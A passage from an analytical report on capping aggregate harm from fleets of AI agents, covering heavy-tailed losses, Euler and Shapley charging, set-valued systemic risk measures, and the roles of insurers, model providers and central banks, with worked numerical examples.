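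Even when agents' losses add up exactly, a risk budget can fail if the losses are extreme enough. Suppose an agent's loss follows a Pareto distribution, exceeding x with probability 1/x^α for x of at least 1. If α is 1 or less, the mean loss is infinite. Expected shortfall (ES) is then infinite at every level, so even one such agent would exceed any finite ES budget.

VaR stays finite, but pooling makes it worse. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that the average of several independent losses of this kind is more likely than a single loss to exceed any level above 1. For two losses with α = 1, the proof takes a few lines. The average reaches x whenever either loss reaches 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The probability that at least one does so is

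2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)²,

which is greater than 1/x, the probability for a single loss.

With α = ½, one agent has a VaR of 10,000 at the 99% level. Two agents have a joint VaR of 20,000 if their losses always rise and fall together, and almost 40,000 if their losses are independent. Following the usual advice to make agents more independent could therefore almost double their joint VaR.

*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) offers the explanation that averaging pulls a loss towards its mean, which is upwards when the mean is infinite. Chen and colleagues also show that the average of several losses can't be larger than a single loss at every level when the mean is finite. This is because the average has the same mean as a single loss.

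Chen and Wang (2024) argue in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that infinite-mean models often fit the data better than the alternatives, even though actual losses are finite. They cite estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents, and between 0.7 and 1.2 for banks' operational losses across eight lines of business. Only two of those eight estimates were significantly below 1. There seem to be no such estimates for AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that agents' losses could become heavy-tailed enough for an insurer's diversification to break down, but it bases this on a run of increasingly serious incidents, not on a fitted distribution.

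A hard limit on how much each agent can lose makes the mean finite and restores the usual bound on ES. The limit has to apply to each agent's loss before the losses are pooled. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) points out that applying the same increasing function to a single loss and to the pooled loss preserves their order. So pooling can still make large payouts more likely when an insurer caps its liability at a fixed sum.

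Even with a limit on each agent's losses, ES depends mostly on where the limit is. Suppose an agent has α = ½, with half its losses below $4 and 1% above $10,000. Its ES at the 99% level is $190,000 if the limit is $1 million, and $1.99 million if the limit is $100 million. An operator might never see a loss large enough to tell which limit applies.

Summed caps work best in this case, as long as they include hard limits. Euler charges, crisis charges and a ledger that charges each action according to its ES can all be used again, but they too are sensitive to the limit. Measuring the losses each agent causes makes no difference here, because the agents' losses already add up.

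### Harms with no common unit

Adding losses also requires a common unit, which is why the agent that ordered supplies and handled medical records needed two budgets. Separate limits for each kind of harm form a vector-valued budget. The agents' caps for each kind can then sum to that kind's limit, and a ledger can keep one balance per kind and admit an action only if every balance has room for it. Euler and crisis charges work within each kind, but adding them into one total requires a rate for converting one kind of harm into another. Separate limits also don't account for whether different harms occur on the same day.

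Suppose a fleet of agents has two kinds of failure, one that causes 100 wrong payments in a day and one that leaks 100 records. One team corrects payments and another contains leaks, and neither can do the other's work. A regulator accepts at most 50 unresolved cases a day, counting both kinds. If the two failures never happen on the same day, each team needs the capacity to handle 50 cases. If they always do, the teams need a combined capacity of at least 150, and there is more than one way to split that minimum. It could be 100 and 50, 75 and 75, or anything in between.

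A set-valued measure reports all the acceptable combinations. Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber (2015), in *Measures of Systemic Risk*, define it for a financial system as

R(Y; k) = {m : Y_(k+m) is acceptable}.

Here k lists the capital each member already has, m lists possible additions, and Y is the outcome for society after all the interactions. For agents, k and m could list safeguards instead. Because the test applies to the final outcome, it doesn't require losses to add up. In the bank run, the set would contain every combination of binding commitments that totals at least 6.5 units.

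A rule that reports one number for each team, such as 50 each when the failures never coincide and 75 each when they always do, would be simpler, but it cannot meet three ordinary conditions at once. Ararat and Feinstein (2024) prove this in *On the Separability of Vector-Valued Risk Measures*. The conditions are that larger losses never lower any team's number, that the rule is convex (a mix of two positions never scores worse than the same mix of their scores), and that it is continuous in a mild sense.

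The proof also assumes that when all the harms are known in advance, the figure for payments stays below a ceiling that depends only on payments. If this figure rose with the number of leaks, then by convexity it would keep rising at least as fast with each additional leak and eventually exceed the ceiling. So the figure can't depend on the number of leaks.

The same theorem applies when the figures belong to agents instead of kinds of harm, and it helps explain why Euler charges behave erratically. These charges respond to other agents' losses, so they must break one of the theorem's conditions. In the earlier three-agent fleet, C's charge jumped from 2 to 100 because A and B had become safer, which breaks the first condition.

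A set avoids the problem but is harder to use. For 100 agents it has 100 dimensions, and someone still has to choose a point in it. Feinstein and colleagues suggest giving every member of a group the same amount, which leaves one dimension per group, and then choosing the cheapest acceptable combination. That again requires a price for each safeguard, though not for each harm. The harms are instead weighed in the test of what is acceptable, as when the regulator counted a leaked record and a wrong payment as one case each.

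## Who could hold the budget, and how would those under it respond?

A company that runs all the agents can hold the budget, because it can see each action and refuse it. No one can do this for agents run by different companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is split along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's limitations but not what customers will do with it. The company that uses the agent knows the job but may not know how the model tends to fail. Some faults appear only when several firms' products work together, so nobody knows about them until the agent is in use.

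The main candidates are insurers, model providers and central banks. By July 2026 each was doing part of the job, but none held a budget covering many companies' agents.

### Insurers

Insurers worry about accumulation risk, the risk that one cause leads to claims on many policies. They could manage it by limiting the total cover they sell to companies that depend on the same foundation model. For example, an insurer willing to lose $1 billion on any one model could sell 20 policies that each pay up to $50 million. Because these caps add up to the budget, total payouts stay within it however correlated the claims are.

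Insurers are some way from doing this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments but nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on them. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from "silent" coverage, meaning older policies that don't mention AI and weren't priced for it.

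For now, insurers rely on low limits and exclusions. Policies written for AI pay at most about $50 million, and some exclude large outages at model providers. Since January 2026, new standard wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover harm to third parties. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley that also applies to directors' and professional liability.

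Neither tool limits the fleet's total harm. A thousand policies with $50 million limits could still cost insurers $50 billion. An exclusion protects the insurer, but the agents do as much harm as before, and their owners or victims bear the losses. Exclusions for faults in a foundation model are also hard to apply. To find out whether the model or the customer's own software caused a loss, the insurer may have to rerun the customer's prompts on the bare model, which is often impossible without good logs.

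Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found no public product that covers the accumulated losses when one model's failure hits many policyholders. They studied public materials rather than contracts, so private arrangements could exist.

They also rank six possible arrangements by how soon they expect each to form. Model providers already promise to cover some customers' legal claims, and companies can already pay for a second supplier. Mutuals, in which companies insure one another, come next, followed by shared reinsurance pools. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified event occurs, are further off because they need a measurable trigger, and the length of an outage may be a poor measure of insured losses. Government guarantees come last.

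A mutual insurer would come closest to holding a shared budget, since members who pay for one another's failures have a reason to inspect one another. The American nuclear industry has one. Under American law, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests exploring a similar structure for frontier AI developers. For companies that use agents, Leung and colleagues think mutuals are most plausible in sectors where members have similar exposures. But those members are also the most likely to claim on the same day, so the mutual would need outside cover for days with many claims.

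### Model providers

A model provider is better placed than an insurer to stop an action, because every agent that runs on its service has to call the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that providers share data with insurers, such as which model version a customer uses and how often its agents make payments. Providers already limit how often customers can call a model, but mainly to manage load. A provider that enforced a risk budget would lose revenue whenever it refused work, and it couldn't see agents that run on its competitors' models.

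### Central banks

In early 2026 a committee of the British Parliament urged the Bank of England to run AI-specific stress tests. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that stress tests were valuable, but described adding AI scenarios to the Bank's existing exercises instead of running a separate test. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, adds that the Bank's cyber and operational tests will probably need to put more weight on disruption that hits many firms at once.

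British regulators can also oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but only after the Treasury designates them. The Treasury had designated none when Breeden wrote in April.

The Bank's work on herding is still at the research stage. In Project Logos, the Bank and the BIS Innovation Hub use language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026) said the work aimed to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding, and could also explore whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere. Seers, writing for Reuters in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, took the speech as a sign that the Bank might write rules specifically for AI, but Breeden said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed".

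A budget limits exposure before trouble starts, whereas a market-wide halt would act afterwards. The Bank of England has some time, since it finds that trading firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding support and other lower-risk tasks. But its responsibilities are limited to the financial system, so a fault shared by retailers' purchasing agents would largely fall outside them.

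### Merging and splitting

Whoever holds the budget has to decide what counts as one member, and owners will adapt to that decision. If each owner is charged for its stand-alone ES, owners can reduce their total charge by merging, because ES is subadditive. For the earlier pair of independent agents that each fail 4% of the time, two separate owners would be charged for a total ES of 160, but a merged owner would be charged for only 103.2, even though the agents would cause the same losses.

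Fixed caps give owners a reason to split. If every agent may spend $50,000, an owner can double its allowance by replacing one agent with two. If the cap applies to each company instead, a company can get a second allowance by setting up a subsidiary. To prevent this, the budget holder would have to add up the use of all agents under common control.

The table shows how mergers affect charges in the earlier fleet of three agents, in which A and B share a model and C uses another. ES is at the 98% level.

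| Charging rule | A and B, separate | A and B, merged | A and C, separate | A and C, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone ES | 200 | 200 | 200 | 102 |
| Shapley | 167.3 | 151 | 118.3 | 102 |
| Euler | 200 | 200 | 102 | 102 |

The Euler rule neither rewards nor penalises a merger, because a merged pair's charge is the sum of the two agents' charges. Under the Shapley rule, merging A and B would lower their combined charge by 16.3 and raise C's by the same amount, although no agent would have become safer or more dangerous.

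Insurers have a similar problem in deciding what counts as one loss. Suppose one bad dataset leads fifty agents to lose $100,000 each, and the policy pays up to $1 million per event. The insurer owes $1 million if the losses are one event and $5 million if they are fifty. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. The paper suggests that AI insurance policies state which shared causes make several losses a single event.

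### Companies that diversify in the same way

An owner can lower its own risk by spreading its work over several models, but if every owner spreads its work in the same way, the owners become more likely to fail together. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) and *Individual versus systemic risk and the regulator's dilemma* (Beale and colleagues, 2011) study this problem for banks.

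For example, two banks each invest 100, and a bank fails if it loses more than 35. They can invest in two independent assets. An investment of 100 in either loses 60 with probability 5%, 30 with probability 15%, and otherwise nothing.

If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability 5%, and both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If both banks instead split their money equally between the assets, a loss of 60 on one asset costs each bank only 30, which it survives. Each bank now fails only if one asset loses 60 and the other loses at least 30, which has probability

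2 × 5% × 15% + 5% × 5% = 1.75%.

Each bank has become much safer, but the two now always fail together, so the probability of a double failure has risen sevenfold, from 0.25% to 1.75%. With different assets, there was also a 9.5% chance that exactly one bank would fail. If a double failure does C times as much damage as a single one, the expected damage is 9.5% + 0.25% × C with different assets and 1.75% × C with the same mix, so different assets are better when C is above about 6.3.

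A budget for total losses would not capture this change, because the banks together always hold 100 of each asset and their combined loss is the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether the losses exceed what individual banks can bear. A budget holder that cares about joint failures therefore has to count them separately from total losses.

Companies that use AI agents could easily end up in the same position. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most application developers keep a backup with another model provider, and three providers dominate the market. Backups make each company less vulnerable to an outage, but companies that regularly split their agents across the same three models are all exposed to the same faults. Beale and colleagues found that when joint failures are especially costly, a regulator should want banks to diversify in different ways. For agents, this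 could mean judging a second provider partly by how many other companies already use it.

### Limits that tighten in a crisis

Limits that respond to current risk can make a crisis worse. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2003) use the title term for risk that comes from people reacting to one another. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed on its opening day in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made the bridge sway more.

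Suppose that each of 100 trading agents has a limit of 2 on its position multiplied by the market's daily volatility. At a volatility of 2%, each can hold 100. Bad news then raises volatility to 2.5%, so each must cut its position to 80. If a single agent had to do this, little else would happen. But together the 100 agents sell 2,000 units, and suppose that every 1,000 units sold adds a quarter of a percentage point to volatility. Volatility reaches 3%, the limit falls to 66.7, and the agents have to sell again. The process settles where

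σ = 2.5 + 0.025 × (100 − 200/σ),

with σ the volatility in per cent and 200/σ the position each agent can hold. The solution is about 3.6%, at which each agent holds 55. News that called for a cut of 20% has led to a cut of 45%, although every agent followed its limit exactly.

The operator could avoid this by calculating the limit at a volatility of 2.5% from the start. Each agent would then hold 80 in calm times and could keep it when bad news arrived. The agents would do less business in calm times, but they wouldn't be forced to sell. The Bank of England similarly wants banks to build up capital that it can release in a crisis, so that they don't have to cut lending when the economy most needs it. The same approach would be dangerous during a cyberattack, when the operator wants agents to stop acting. A sensible budget might let agents keep existing positions under stress but restrict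 new actions that they can't reverse.

Insurers can also cut coverage suddenly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they excluded terrorism from policies, and many borrowers could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recounts that this halted construction projects and grounded aircraft until the government intervened. If companies needed insurance to run AI agents, a large loss could similarly force many of them to switch their agents off at the same time.

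### Who pays for prevention

A company that makes its agents safer pays the whole cost, while some of the benefit goes to other companies that its agents might have harmed or infected. Nagaraj and Lee prove that companies linked by contagion therefore invest too little in prevention, and that each company's shortfall is proportional to how much it endangers its neighbours.

Suppose there are four similar companies. Removing a fraction c of the danger from one company's agents costs that company 50c², saves it 20c, and saves the other three a total of 60c. The company does best by choosing c so that the extra cost equals its own extra saving:

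100c = 20, so c = 20%.

The best choice for the group counts the other companies' savings too:

100c = 80, so c = 80%.

Compared with no prevention, each company gains 14 if all four choose 20% and 32 if all four choose 80%. But if only one company moves from 20% to 80%, its gain drops from 14 to −4, so no company will go first.

The mandatory minimum that Nagaraj and Lee favour would close the gap. Here, a minimum of 80% would leave every company better off. Ordinary caps would not close the gap, because a company already within its cap gains nothing by making its agents safer. But a single minimum doesn't suit every company. One whose agents endanger nobody else should stop at 20%, and forcing it up to 80% would cost it 32 to save only 16. A tax on each company's contribution to a system-wide crisis would account for such differences, if someone could measure that contribution.

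Attackers adapt too. Nagaraj and Lee show that when companies spend more on detection, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort shifts it towards irreversible actions, where detection doesn't help. A company could therefore catch more attacks and still be at greater risk from the worst ones.

### The size of the budget, the level and newcomers

The mathematics does not determine how much harm is acceptable. A company's directors can decide how much of its own money to risk, and an insurer can base its limit on its capital. But when the harm falls on people who neither own nor use the agents, the choice is political, and a legislature or a regulator accountable to it has a better claim to decide than an insurer or a model provider.

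The level at which the budget holder measures ES affects what share of the budget each agent uses. Suppose one agent loses 100 with probability 0.4% and another loses 10 with probability 4%. At the 95% level, both have an ES of 8. At the 99% level, the first has an ES of 40 and the second an ES of 10. Owners of agents with rare, large failures would therefore have reason to argue for the lower level.

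The period matters as much as the level. A daily ES at the 99% level averages losses over the worst 1% of days, or three to four days a year. Insurers often plan for the loss they expect once in 100 or 250 years, and the 250-year standard corresponds to about one day in 91,000. A fleet could therefore be well within a daily budget and far outside an insurer's limit.

Once the whole budget is allocated, a newcomer can get a share only if someone else gives one up or the budget grows. The holder could allocate shares according to past use, but companies would then have a reason to run more agents before the rules took effect. An auction would avoid this, though a large company might buy shares to keep competitors out. A ledger that resets each day would let newcomers compete on equal terms, but the holder would have to refuse useful work once the budget ran out. The holder could also reserve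 part of the budget for newcomers, but that part would go unused until they arrived.

How much of the budget a newcomer needs depends on the allocation rule. Suppose A and B are already running, and C wants to join under a budget of 202 at the 98% level. If the agents' stand-alone ES figures must fit within the budget, C needs 100, so A and B would each have to cut their activity to 51%. Under the Euler rule, C needs only 2 and can join without displacing anyone. A newcomer that brings a different model can therefore join much more easily under the Euler rule, but its owner can't rely on the amount it needs staying low, because that amount can jump when A and B cut their activity.
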